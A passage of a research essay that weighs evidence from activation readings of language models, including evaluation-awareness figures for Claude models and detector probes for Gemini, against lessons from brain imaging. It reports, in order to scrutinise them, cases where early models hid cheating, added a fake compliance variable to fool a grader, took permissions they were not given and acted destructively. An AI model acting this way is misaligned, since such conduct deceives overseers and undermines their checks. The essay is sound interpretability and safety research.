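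At least two other explanations predict much the same results. The model may represent only that a text looks like a benchmark, and nothing about who is asking or why. Or the activations may contain only details of the task, from which the verbalizer identifies the benchmark. Rewriting the chemistry question removed its exam format along with the reason to suspect a test, so both explanations would also predict fewer flags. One of the descriptions counted as aware, "Consistent with swebench task format", fits recognition of a format at least as well as suspicion of a test.

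This may not matter much for a famous benchmark, since a model that recognises SWE-bench has nearly everything it needs to conclude that it is being tested. It matters more for safety tests, which are supposed to look like real situations. Researchers could separate the explanations by keeping the format and changing the situation, for instance with real conversations in which students paste in exam questions. If the NLA flagged these as often as benchmark questions, it would probably be tracking the format.

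The blackmail test comes closest to having a known answer, because Opus 4.6 sometimes writes that it suspects a test. The NLA's descriptions showed this suspicion in fewer transcripts than the model's own writing did. Some of the misses happened because the NLA sampled only fifty tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. But even at tokens right next to the written suspicion, the descriptions didn't mention it. A low NLA rate is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't suspect a test.

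### Figures for newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model offered only to selected partners, reports readings from automated audits in which another model puts Claude in difficult situations over many turns. Anthropic applied a verbalizer just before each of Claude's replies and found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns, mostly without Claude mentioning it in writing. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns.

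The same readings give much higher figures when counted by conversation or by investigation. About 29% of conversations contained some unwritten awareness, as did more than half of the full investigations, each of which can include several conversations. Anthropic thinks some investigations count only because the auditing model discussed the evaluation openly towards the end.

Anthropic also built a linear probe for evaluation awareness from the difference between two average activations, but its scores correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results. Anthropic calls the probe noisy and puts more trust in transcripts that both methods flag. This is sensible, but two methods that mostly disagree can't both be good measures of the same thing, and both could respond to text that merely looks like a test.

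An intervention gives better evidence that these representations affect behaviour. Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from directions representing being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. The model wrote about its suspicions less often and misbehaved somewhat more, mainly by cooperating with users who wanted help with misuse. Deception barely increased, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 on deception. Steering along random directions generally had smaller effects.

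Something represented along those directions seems to make the model behave better in audits. It could be the model's suspicion that it is being tested, or a more general caution that the directions also represent. The experiment also measures an average, so it can't show that suspicion explains any particular refusal.

The latest figures come from a third procedure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores it out of 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's suspicion that it is being tested to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

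The main objection from cheema is that Anthropic hardly estimates how much evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This seems right, because the scoring rule includes a causal claim, and a judge can't tell from readings alone what the model would have done without the suspicion. Karvonen and colleagues gave strong models similar readings, and the models got no better at predicting how a changed prompt would affect behaviour. The 43% is best understood as the share of transcripts in which a judge saw a connection. The earlier 16% and 7.6% come from different rules, so comparing them with the 43% can't show whether awareness has grown since Opus 4.6.

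Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Claims about concealment

Anthropic's most striking claims are about models that break rules and hide it. The three findings below come from early versions of Mythos Preview. The first two are each based on a single episode, and the third on a comparison of many coding sessions.

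| What happened | Visible in the transcript | Added by the activations | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search turned up an answer that the model had instructions not to look at | It submitted the answer without disclosing the leak, and reasoned that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight" | The search was an accident, and the model saw its own excuse as somewhat insincere | None reported |
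| The model used macros (small automated scripts) despite an instruction not to | It added an unused variable called No_macro_used and set it to "True" | It was thinking about an automated grader and how to mislead it | None, as Anthropic acknowledges |
| The model took destructive actions, such as overwriting another developer's work | The actions themselves, and whether the model deliberated first | Beforehand, directions for positive emotions were more active and those for careful thinking less active than before harmless choices | Steering along these directions changed how often the actions occurred |

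The transcript alone establishes the concealment in the first case, because the model wrote out its reasons for adjusting the margin of error. From the activations, Anthropic infers that the search was probably an accident, since no worrying SAE features appeared while the model wrote the query. Another episode shows why that inference is weak. The model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, and the verbalizer's descriptions referred to grading on about 10% of the tokens, but no SAE feature for grading appeared. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suggests that the SAE may be too small to have learned the feature. If so, the SAE could also lack a feature for deliberately looking up an answer.

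The verbalizer may also be unreliable. The system prompt in the deleted-file episode stated that most of the reward came from making failing tests pass, so the verbalizer's descriptions could have mentioned grading only because the prompt did.

In the macro case, the variable's name already suggests an attempt to look compliant, since the variable has no other function. The descriptions add that the intended audience was a grader, but someone reading the script might guess that too. A useful control would be to give the transcript to another copy of the model and ask it what the variable was for. To test the causal claim, Anthropic could weaken whatever activations represent the grader and see whether the model still adds the variable.

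The finding about destructive actions has the best support, with evidence from runs both with and without steering. Anthropic cut real transcripts off just before a destructive action and let the model continue under different steering. Steering towards emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" led to less deliberation and more destructive actions, while steering towards frustration or careful thinking had the opposite effect. The same directions also differed in ordinary runs without steering. But this finding is about a tendency, and it doesn't show whether the model believed it was doing anything wrong.

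Another steering experiment shows how hard it is to infer such a belief from an active feature. In one session, a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched for login credentials it hadn't been given. Weakening the feature made the search less common because the model stuck to ordinary methods, but strengthening it did too, because the model stopped and refused. The feature's activity alone therefore doesn't show whether it was making the search more or less likely.

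Anthropic concluded that the model represented this search as risky, but found no clear evidence that it knew the search was wrong. In its later, less guarded summary for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says its analyses indicate that the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" when it acts recklessly or destructively. Readers should check whether "aware" rests on more than active features of this kind.

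### Detectors

An activation reading can be useful even if nobody knows what the model believed. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic used SAE features to flag transcripts in which a concept such as deception was unusually active. It removed groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, then reviewed the most concerning ones by hand. In one flagged transcript, a "guilt and shame" feature was active when the model emptied some files because it had no tool for deleting them. The flag helped a reviewer find a flaw in the training task, whether or not the model represented its own action as shameful.

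Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how often such a detector is wrong. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates below are for research probes on test data, not for the deployed system.

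| | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks missed in conversations of several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on short, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
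| False alarms on long, harmless coding prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

None of these probes was trained on long prompts. The linear probe averages its score over the whole text, and the attention probe takes an average that gives some tokens more weight. Both work tolerably on short prompts and fail almost completely on long ones. The selected probe instead averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which gives long texts more chances to trigger a false alarm. One variant that relied on single high-scoring tokens wrongly flagged 44% of the long, harmless prompts.

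Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, cutting its misses on them to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

The tests are fairly realistic but partly artificial. The ordinary short prompts include real coding requests with personal details removed, and the long ones, often more than 900,000 tokens, combine such requests with public code. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so even a false positive rate of 0.7% could mean that most flags are wrong. Kramár and colleagues therefore weighted a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when choosing thresholds. They also tested a system that sends a prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's result is inconclusive. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower error than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty in these comparisons is large.

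These error rates can be measured because cybersecurity experts can judge whether a request asks for help with an attack without deciding whether Gemini "recognised" the attack or "thought" about it. The probe might even succeed by detecting a style of writing. It could then fail if the style of requests changed, but testing it on the new requests would reveal the problem, as testing did with long prompts.

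A language model that reads only the text does about as well as the probe. This also doesn't matter to a detector's users, for whom the language model is just an alternative that costs over ten thousand times as much to run. It would have been a serious objection if Kramár and colleagues had claimed to read Gemini's thoughts, because the text could explain the probe's success.

The NLA results could be treated in the same way. As a detector of whether a transcript comes from an evaluation, the NLA correctly flags 26% of SWE-bench problems and wrongly flags under 1% of claude.ai conversations. These are proper error rates because Anthropic knows which transcripts are evaluations, but that also means it doesn't need the detector. Anthropic wants to know whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test, and collecting more transcripts of either kind won't provide labels for that.

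### Grading a sentence from a system card

Anthropic writes that in two of Mythos Preview's cover-ups, the model "internally represented that action as a rule violation while taking it" and then obscured what it had done. One involved the leaked answer. In the other, the model gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have, using code that disabled itself afterwards.

Even without the activations, both transcripts show the model doing something it shouldn't have. The first also shows deliberate concealment, in the model's own words. The second is less clear, because the model wrote that the code disabled itself to keep later file comparisons clean, which Anthropic accepts is technically plausible. The claim that this step was concealment depends largely on the verbalizer, which described it as "cleanup to avoid detection". The verbalizer may have based that description on the model's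 earlier remark that its approach was "sneaky".

The next part of the sentence, "represented that action as a rule violation", seems probable. In the leaked-answer case, features for cheating became strongly active only after the answer appeared. The prohibition had been in the prompt all along, so its presence alone can't explain the change. But the forbidden answer was new, and a model could connect it with the prohibition without judging its own conduct. The verbalizer's descriptions agree with the features, but both are based on activations from the same run, so they aren't independent evidence.

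Readers can't infer from the sentence that representing the violation caused the cover-up, or how often this happens. Anthropic describes such cases as rare. It found them in early versions of the model and hasn't seen this behaviour in the final one.

An experiment could raise or lower the grade. Anthropic could restart the leaked-answer run many times from just after the answer appeared, reduce the cheating features in half of the new runs, and count how often the model disclosed the leak in each half. If it disclosed the leak equally often in both, the model may still have represented a rule violation, but there would be no evidence that this led it to hide anything.

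## The comparison with locating mental functions in the brain

Concluding that Mythos Preview represented a rule violation because cheating features became active is like concluding that a person is afraid, or expects a reward, because part of their brain became active. Brain researchers have been making and correcting such claims since long before language models existed, so their mistakes are a useful guide to the ones we should expect when interpreting a model's activations.

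### Lesions, stimulation and scanners

In 1861, the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had seemed to understand speech but could say little except "tan". He found damage in the left frontal lobe. A second patient, who could say only a few words, had damage in much the same place, and Broca concluded that people need this region, now called Broca's area, to produce speech.

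This was a localisation claim, meaning that some mental function depends on one part of the brain more than on the rest. Two patients couldn't establish it, because brain damage rarely stays within one area. In 2007, Dronkers and colleagues scanned the two preserved brains and found damage much deeper than Broca could see from the surface. The damage extended to fibres that connect distant regions, so the patients' loss of speech may have had less to do with Broca's area than he thought.

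Later researchers looked for dissociations, in which damage removes one ability and spares another. If a patient understands speech but can't produce it, the two abilities may depend on different parts of the brain. But speaking might also be harder than understanding, in which case almost any damage would affect it first. In 1874, Carl Wernicke described patients with damage further back in the brain who spoke fluently but understood little. Difficulty can't explain both patterns, so a double dissociation like this is much better evidence that the abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

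The ablation in Chameleon-7B hurt navigation but not logic, which is half of a double dissociation. The other half would be finding a direction whose removal hurts logic but not navigation.

Surgeons could also intervene directly. From the 1930s, Wilder Penfield in Montreal applied small electric currents to the surface of the brain while operating on epilepsy patients who were awake. At some sites the current made a hand move, and at others it stopped the patient mid-sentence. In 1989, Ojemann and colleagues reported that the sites where a current interrupted object naming varied a great deal among 117 patients.

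These methods are limited to people who have brain damage or need surgery. Functional MRI (fMRI), which researchers developed in the early 1990s, works on healthy volunteers. It measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. It records these changes in small blocks called voxels, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. Because fMRI doesn't intervene on the brain, it can show which activity varies with a task, as a probe does, but not which activity the task requires.

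### Errors in brain imaging

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in 8,064 voxels. The difference passed a threshold of p < 0.001 in 16 of them.

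That threshold wrongly flags about one voxel in a thousand when there is no real effect, so we would expect about eight false positives. Sixteen isn't surprising, because neighbouring voxels share noise and tend to pass together. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests with either of two standard methods, no voxel passed, even at a much looser threshold.

In the full paper, Bennett and colleagues counted how often other researchers skipped this correction. It was missing from 67 of 260 relevant studies from 2008 in the journal NeuroImage, and 33 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had skipped it.

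Interpretability researchers can easily make the same mistake. If someone tests each of the 16,384 features in an SAE for a difference between deceptive and honest runs, a threshold of p < 0.001 will produce about 16 "deception features" even if no feature truly differs. The same corrections would remove most of them.

They wouldn't help with the random networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, despite the title. The salmon's brain carried no information about the photographs, whereas a random network passes on information about its input, so a probe's success on it is genuine. Méloux and colleagues describe the salmon as a simple oversight with a known remedy, and think interpretability has deeper problems.

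A different error affected studies that linked brain activity to personality. Vul and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that many reported correlations above 0.8, higher than the measurements should allow. If a brain measure has a reliability of 0.7 and a questionnaire 0.8, even a perfect underlying relationship should appear as a correlation of only about √(0.7 × 0.8), or 0.75. They surveyed the researchers behind 55 articles. More than half had calculated a correlation for every voxel, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the average correlation among those.

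As Bennett and colleagues explain, this procedure favours voxels whose noise happens to strengthen the correlation. Suppose a study has 16 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. About a dozen voxels will correlate with the questionnaire at above 0.7 by chance, so the study will report an average correlation above 0.7. In a new group of 16 people, the average correlation for the same voxels would be close to zero.

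The remedy is to choose voxels using half of the data and measure the correlation in the other half. The same separation matters for interventions on models. In the Gemma study, the effect of removing features fell by more than half when Tiwari and colleagues chose and tested them on separate statements, probably in part because using the same statements for both had inflated it.

Errors can also come from standard software. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) ran 3 million group analyses on resting scans of 499 healthy people, as if these people had been doing tasks. Since there was no task, any effect was false, and about 5% of analyses should have found one. With some common settings, the three main software packages found false effects in up to 70% of analyses.

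The problem was in how the software tested clusters, which are groups of neighbouring voxels that all pass an initial threshold. To test whether a cluster was larger than chance would produce, the software assumed that the similarity in noise between voxels falls off quickly with distance and that noise is equally smooth all over the brain. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) explains that real scans violate both assumptions. The errors were worst when the initial threshold was loose (p = 0.01).

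Many people took this to mean that most fMRI research was worthless, because the 2016 paper said the results cast doubt on about 40,000 studies. According to Discover's article *Cluster Failure*, one of the researchers later clarified that 40,000 was simply the total number of fMRI studies. The 2018 paper estimates that at least 10% of 23,000 published studies used the loose threshold, and some of their findings will be true anyway.

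A technical reply, *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argues that the method fails only with a loose threshold, and that this was already well known. The first claim seems slightly too generous, because in the 2018 results the standard methods still performed poorly on one set of scans under a strict threshold.

Eklund and colleagues' approach is probably more useful to interpretability researchers than the details of the software. They ran the whole procedure on data where there should have been no effect to find. Such data can be hard to obtain. An alternative test that makes fewer assumptions also gave too many false positives in some analyses, apparently because the resting scans contained artefacts from sources such as breathing and heartbeat. For scans from one site, the error rate became acceptable only after the researchers retrained an artefact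 detector on that site's data.

Even without a faulty method, the answer can depend on who does the analysis. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans and asked them to test the same nine hypotheses. No two teams used the same workflow. On one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams reported a significant result, and on each of three others, only 5.7% did. Teams disagreed most on the remaining five, where between 21.4% and 37.1% reported a significant result.

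The data were more informative than these figures suggest. Teams that disagreed about a hypothesis often had very similar statistical maps partway through their analyses, and combining information across teams showed substantial agreement about which regions were active. So some of the disagreement came from how teams turned similar maps into yes-or-no answers.

Readings of language models also depend on the analyst's choices. Anthropic's figure for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, for example, depended heavily on whether Anthropic counted turns, conversations or investigations. Giving 70 teams the activations from the blackmail run and asking each whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test would show how far their answers agree.

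### Reverse inference

All of these errors concern whether activity is really there. Even if it is, a researcher who wants to know what the person was thinking still has to infer a mental process from the activity, which is called reverse inference. Most imaging experiments support the opposite inference. They have people read, for example, and find which regions become active.

Poldrack's 2006 paper *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* described an "epidemic" of reverse inference that included his own papers. In one study, a brain region called the striatum was active when people punished someone who had cheated them, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another, the striatum of mother rats was more active when they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding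 than cocaine".

These arguments aren't valid as deductions, because a region that is active during reward may also be active during other things. Poldrack's point was that they can still provide some evidence, and that we can calculate how much. Written with odds, Bayes' rule is

odds after seeing activity = odds before × P(active | process) / P(active | no process)

The fraction on the right is the Bayes factor. By convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong.

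Poldrack calculated how strongly activity in Broca's area indicates that a person is processing language. He searched BrainMap, a database with 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, for activity inside a cube 20 mm wide in that area.

| | Area active | Area not active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons involving language | 166 | 703 | 19.1% |
| Other comparisons | 199 | 2,154 | 8.5% |

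The Bayes factor is 19.1 / 8.5, or about 2.3. If we thought there was a 50% chance that someone was processing language, seeing activity in the area should raise it to 69%. A 10% chance should rise only to about 20%. Seeing no activity is even weaker evidence, since it would lower a 50% chance to about 47%.

This is weak evidence for what may be the best-known localisation claim in brain research, because the area isn't selective. Judging by their labels, more than half of the comparisons that activated it had nothing to do with language.

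A region's selectivity matters more than how reliably a process activates it. If every language comparison had activated the area, but so had 44% of other comparisons, the Bayes factor would still be about 2.3. If language had activated it only 19.1% of the time, as in the real data, but other tasks had activated it 1% of the time, the Bayes factor would be about 19, and a 50% chance that language was involved would rise to 95%. The inference therefore requires measuring how often other tasks activate the region, as well as how often language does.

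The size of the region also matters. With a cube 4 mm wide, the Bayes factor rose to 4.5, and with one 40 mm wide it fell to 1.7. The region researchers usually call Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher later found that Broca's area contains parts that respond selectively to language next to parts that respond to demanding tasks of any kind, so a large cube mixes the two.

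Poldrack's estimate may understate how selective the area is for language. BrainMap recorded what each experiment was about, but people may also use language in experiments about something else, for instance by silently naming shapes they have to remember. Poldrack was more concerned that the database's categories, such as "attention" and "memory", were too coarse to match the processes that psychologists want to detect.

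People kept making reverse inferences anyway. In 2011, the New York Times published an article that used activity in a brain region called the insula as evidence that people love their iPhones. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied that the insula could reflect several different processes, and that studies of decision making link it more often to negative emotions than to positive ones.

Larger databases have made selectivity easier to estimate, but they haven't ended the arguments about it. In 2015, Lieberman and Eisenberger used one called Neurosynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region in the middle of the brain, is selective for pain. Yarkoni, who had developed Neurosynth, argued in *Still not selective* that the database supported none of their main conclusions.

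The same calculation applies to the blackmail case. Suppose we initially put the chance that Opus 4.6 suspected a test at 30%. A reading as selective as activity in Broca's area would raise this to about 49%, while one with a Bayes factor of 20 would raise it to about 90%. So whether the tool's sentence about a "constructed scenario" should convince us depends on how often the tool produces such sentences when the model suspects nothing.

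The base rate of activation is much easier to measure in models than in brains. Poldrack wrote in 2011 that base rates for brains had been hard to obtain until recently, because they require data from thousands of experiments. In a model, a researcher can measure how often a direction is active across a million ordinary documents. Estimating how often it is active during real suspicion is harder, because the researcher has to know which runs involve real suspicion.

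Poldrack also recommended supporting such inferences with behavioural evidence. In a study of moral dilemmas, Greene and colleagues inferred from brain activity that some dilemmas engage emotion more than others. They also found that people took longer to approve of actions such as pushing someone off a bridge, which suggested emotional conflict. Opus 4.6's written suspicion in similar runs could support the activation reading in the same way, unless both were just responses to an implausible story.

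### Patterns that can be decoded

One response to poor selectivity is to look at the pattern of activity across many voxels, because a pattern may be specific to a mental state even when the total activity in a region isn't. Researchers train a classifier, usually a linear one, on these patterns and test whether it can predict which picture someone is looking at. This is essentially a linear probe, and Haufe and colleagues were writing about decoders of this kind when they gave their warning about weights.

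Inferring a mental state from a pattern of brain activity is still reverse inference. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* gives the example of a pattern that appears when people report anxiety. Seeing that pattern in someone else shows that they are anxious only if other mental states don't also produce it.

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein also challenged many researchers' assumption that decoding information from a brain region with a classifier is strong evidence that the region represents it. The classifier might rely on differences in activity that no other part of the brain uses. One defence is that a linear classifier only computes a weighted sum, which is roughly what a neuron does with its inputs, so anything it finds should be available to other neurons. Ritchie and colleagues reply that information can be available to other neurons without being used by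 them.

This defence is stronger for language models than for brains. A voxel is an average over a huge number of neurons, and no neuron receives voxels as input. The later layers of a transformer do take weighted sums of the same numbers that a probe reads, but they may never use the particular sum that the probe computes, as the experiments on phrase boundaries in BERT suggest.

In 2007, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher found a way to test, without intervening in the brain, whether it uses the information that can be decoded from it. They flashed pictures of objects very briefly and asked people to name each object's category. The category could be decoded from activity patterns both in early visual areas and in a later area that responds to objects. However, the patterns were clearer on trials that people got right only in the later area. There was no sign that people's answers depended on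 how clear the patterns in the early areas were.

Ritchie and colleagues favour tests that tie decoding to behaviour. One such test checks whether people respond faster to pictures that lie further from the classifier's boundary between two categories. A similar test for a truth probe would check whether a model is more confident on statements with more extreme scores. This test is easy to run but only shows a correlation, so a researcher who can ablate the probe's direction should do that as well.

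### The microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether better data would solve most of these problems, using a system that people already understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) in the chip from an early Atari games console while it loaded Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the chip as if it were a brain.

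When they disabled the transistors one at a time, 1,565 of the removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games from loading. Only one or two of the games needed the remaining transistors, about 385 in all. By the logic of lesion studies, those that only Donkey Kong needed are "Donkey Kong transistors".

Each transistor does a small part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers, and isn't specific to any game. If only Donkey Kong happens to carry a digit in a certain position while loading, the transistor that carries it will look specific to Donkey Kong. With a different set of games, the list of "specific" transistors would probably change.

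Other methods were misleading in similar ways. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them was directly involved in setting that brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were a by-product of the computation.

The methods did find some real structure. One picked out signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Another correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which collects results, but it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

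Jonas and Kording conclude that none of this amounts to understanding how the chip works, and that more data wouldn't have helped because they already had all of it. They suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one sum, instead of running a whole game. They also warn against generalising too freely from a chip to a brain.

A transistor may be too small a unit. Disabling the whole graphics chip would presumably have revealed something about its function, though Jonas and Kording don't think that would count as understanding either. Their standard is also higher than many practical purposes require. Someone who only wanted to know which game was loading could probably train an accurate classifier on the transistors' activity, just as Google can detect requests for cyberattacks without knowing how Gemini represents them.

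The experiment gives strong reason to doubt that complete access to a model's activations would reveal its thoughts. Jonas and Kording had complete recordings of a microprocessor and could make exact changes to it, but they would still have drawn false conclusions if they hadn't already known how it worked.

### Facts and language inside models

Researchers have tried to locate functions in language models in much the same way. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues looked for where a model stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

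1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record every activation.
2. They add noise to the starting numbers for "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle".
3. They repeat the noisy run but copy back one activation from the first run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Copying back activations from the middle layers at the last token of the subject had a large effect, and much of it depended on the MLPs. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs retrieve the fact. They then changed the weights of one MLP so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it still did so when the question was reworded. The successful edit seemed to confirm that they had found where the model retrieves the fact.

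This confirmation was weaker than it seemed. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fact is easier to change at the layers where causal tracing locates it, and found almost no relationship. They could change facts by editing layers where tracing gave little sign of them, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results did.

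This may happen because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose a middle layer normally adds 4 to the score for "Seattle". If an edit makes an earlier layer add 7 to the score for "Rome", the model will answer "Rome", even though the middle layer still retrieves "Seattle". Similarly, glasses correct short sight without changing the eyeball shape that causes it.

This shows that finding where a model normally does something is a separate problem from finding the best place to change it. Causal tracing could still be right about where models retrieve facts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar distinction. The effect of restoring one activation is well defined and measurable, but it doesn't establish that the mechanism is located there, because several pathways may each be enough to produce the answer.

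*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) applies a method from neuroscience to language models. To find a person's language areas, researchers compare brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave the same materials to 18 language models and picked out the units (individual numbers in the activations) that responded most selectively to sentences. Disabling these units badly damaged performance on language tests, while disabling the same number of random units did not. The selected units also predicted recordings from human language areas better than random units did.

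This is better evidence than a probe would provide, because it includes an intervention. But random units are a fairly weak comparison, since disabling units with massive activations, for example, can damage a model whatever those units represent. A more informative comparison would use units that are just as active as the selected ones but respond equally to sentences and made-up words. Besides having grammar and meaning, sentences also have tokens that are more common and easier to predict than those in lists of made-up words.

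A double dissociation would help here too, but it is hard to obtain in a language model, which does everything through text. People who have lost most of their language can still do sums or play chess, but a model that can't process sentences can hardly show whether it can still reason. AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units specialised for reasoning and for understanding other people's thoughts, and found them in some models but not others. So even a well-supported localisation result in one model may not hold in another.

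### Noise ceilings

Because scanners are noisy, a completely correct theory of what a brain region represents can still leave much of the recorded activity unexplained. Researchers allow for this by estimating a noise ceiling, the best score any theory could achieve.

They can do this by showing people the same pictures twice. Suppose 60% of the variance in a region's response depends on the picture, and the other 40% is noise that differs each time. The two sets of responses will have a correlation of about 0.6, and even a perfect theory will explain only 60% of the variance in a single recording. A theory that explains 45% has therefore explained three-quarters of the variance that depends on the picture.

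No such allowance applies to a language model, because its activations are the same each time it processes the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. The ceiling is therefore essentially 100%. When an NLA explains 70% of the variance, the other 30% is all text-dependent structure that the reading missed, not measurement error.

Some of that structure may not matter to the rest of the model, but Engels and colleagues' experiments on SAE errors suggest that some of it does.

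Researchers still need error bars and corrections for multiple tests, even though they can reproduce a model's activations exactly. Fifty prompts are only a sample of those a model might receive, and models usually generate text partly at random.

### What is easier in a model and what is easier in a brain

In most other technical respects, models are much easier to study. A researcher can record every activation, rerun the same computation many times with one change, and compare the result with a copy of the network with random weights. Nobody can do any of this with a person. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe swapping one concept for another inside Claude as an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists".

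Brain researchers start out knowing far more about their subject than researchers who interpret models do. Anatomists have traced the fibres that run from the eye to the back of the brain, which gives some support to the claim that this area processes vision. Most people's brains also have broadly the same layout, which develops in broadly the same way, and many regions have counterparts in animals whose neurons researchers can record one by one. Researchers who find a direction for a concept in a model have no such background knowledge to draw on, and training the same model again from a different random start would probably put the concept along a different direction.

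Brain researchers also have independent evidence about mental processes. Psychologists had studied memory and reading for about a century before anyone had a scanner, and neurologists had described thousands of patients. People's reports are imperfect, but when someone in a scanner says a picture of a snake frightens her, researchers can reasonably use her report as a label. They have no comparable label for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Findings about models also have little time to accumulate, since developers replace a model within months and researchers have to find the directions again.

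Models are easier to measure than brains, but interpretations of their activations are harder to check. Errors from bad measurement should therefore be less of a problem for interpretability than they were for brain imaging, provided researchers correct for multiple tests, use separate data for selection and testing, and try their methods on cases where there is nothing to find. These precautions cost less with a model than with a scanner, so researchers have little excuse for skipping them.

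Researchers can misinterpret a model's activations in almost the same ways as brain recordings. More precise recording does not make a direction selective, and even a clean ablation can make a component look specific to one task, like the "Donkey Kong transistor", if the researcher tests too few tasks. Poldrack's demand for selectivity is probably the most useful idea in the imaging literature for reading activations. A researcher who reports that a "deception" direction was active should also report how often it is active in honest runs on similar topics.

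The localisation claims that have held up best in neuroscience are those supported by very different methods. Damage to the visual area at the back of the brain causes blindness in a predictable part of the visual field, electrical stimulation there makes people see flashes of light, and scans show that the area is active when people look at things. Each method has weaknesses, but it is unlikely that all of them would lead to the same wrong answer. The evidence for evaluation awareness in Claude also comes from several methods, but their results agree much less well.
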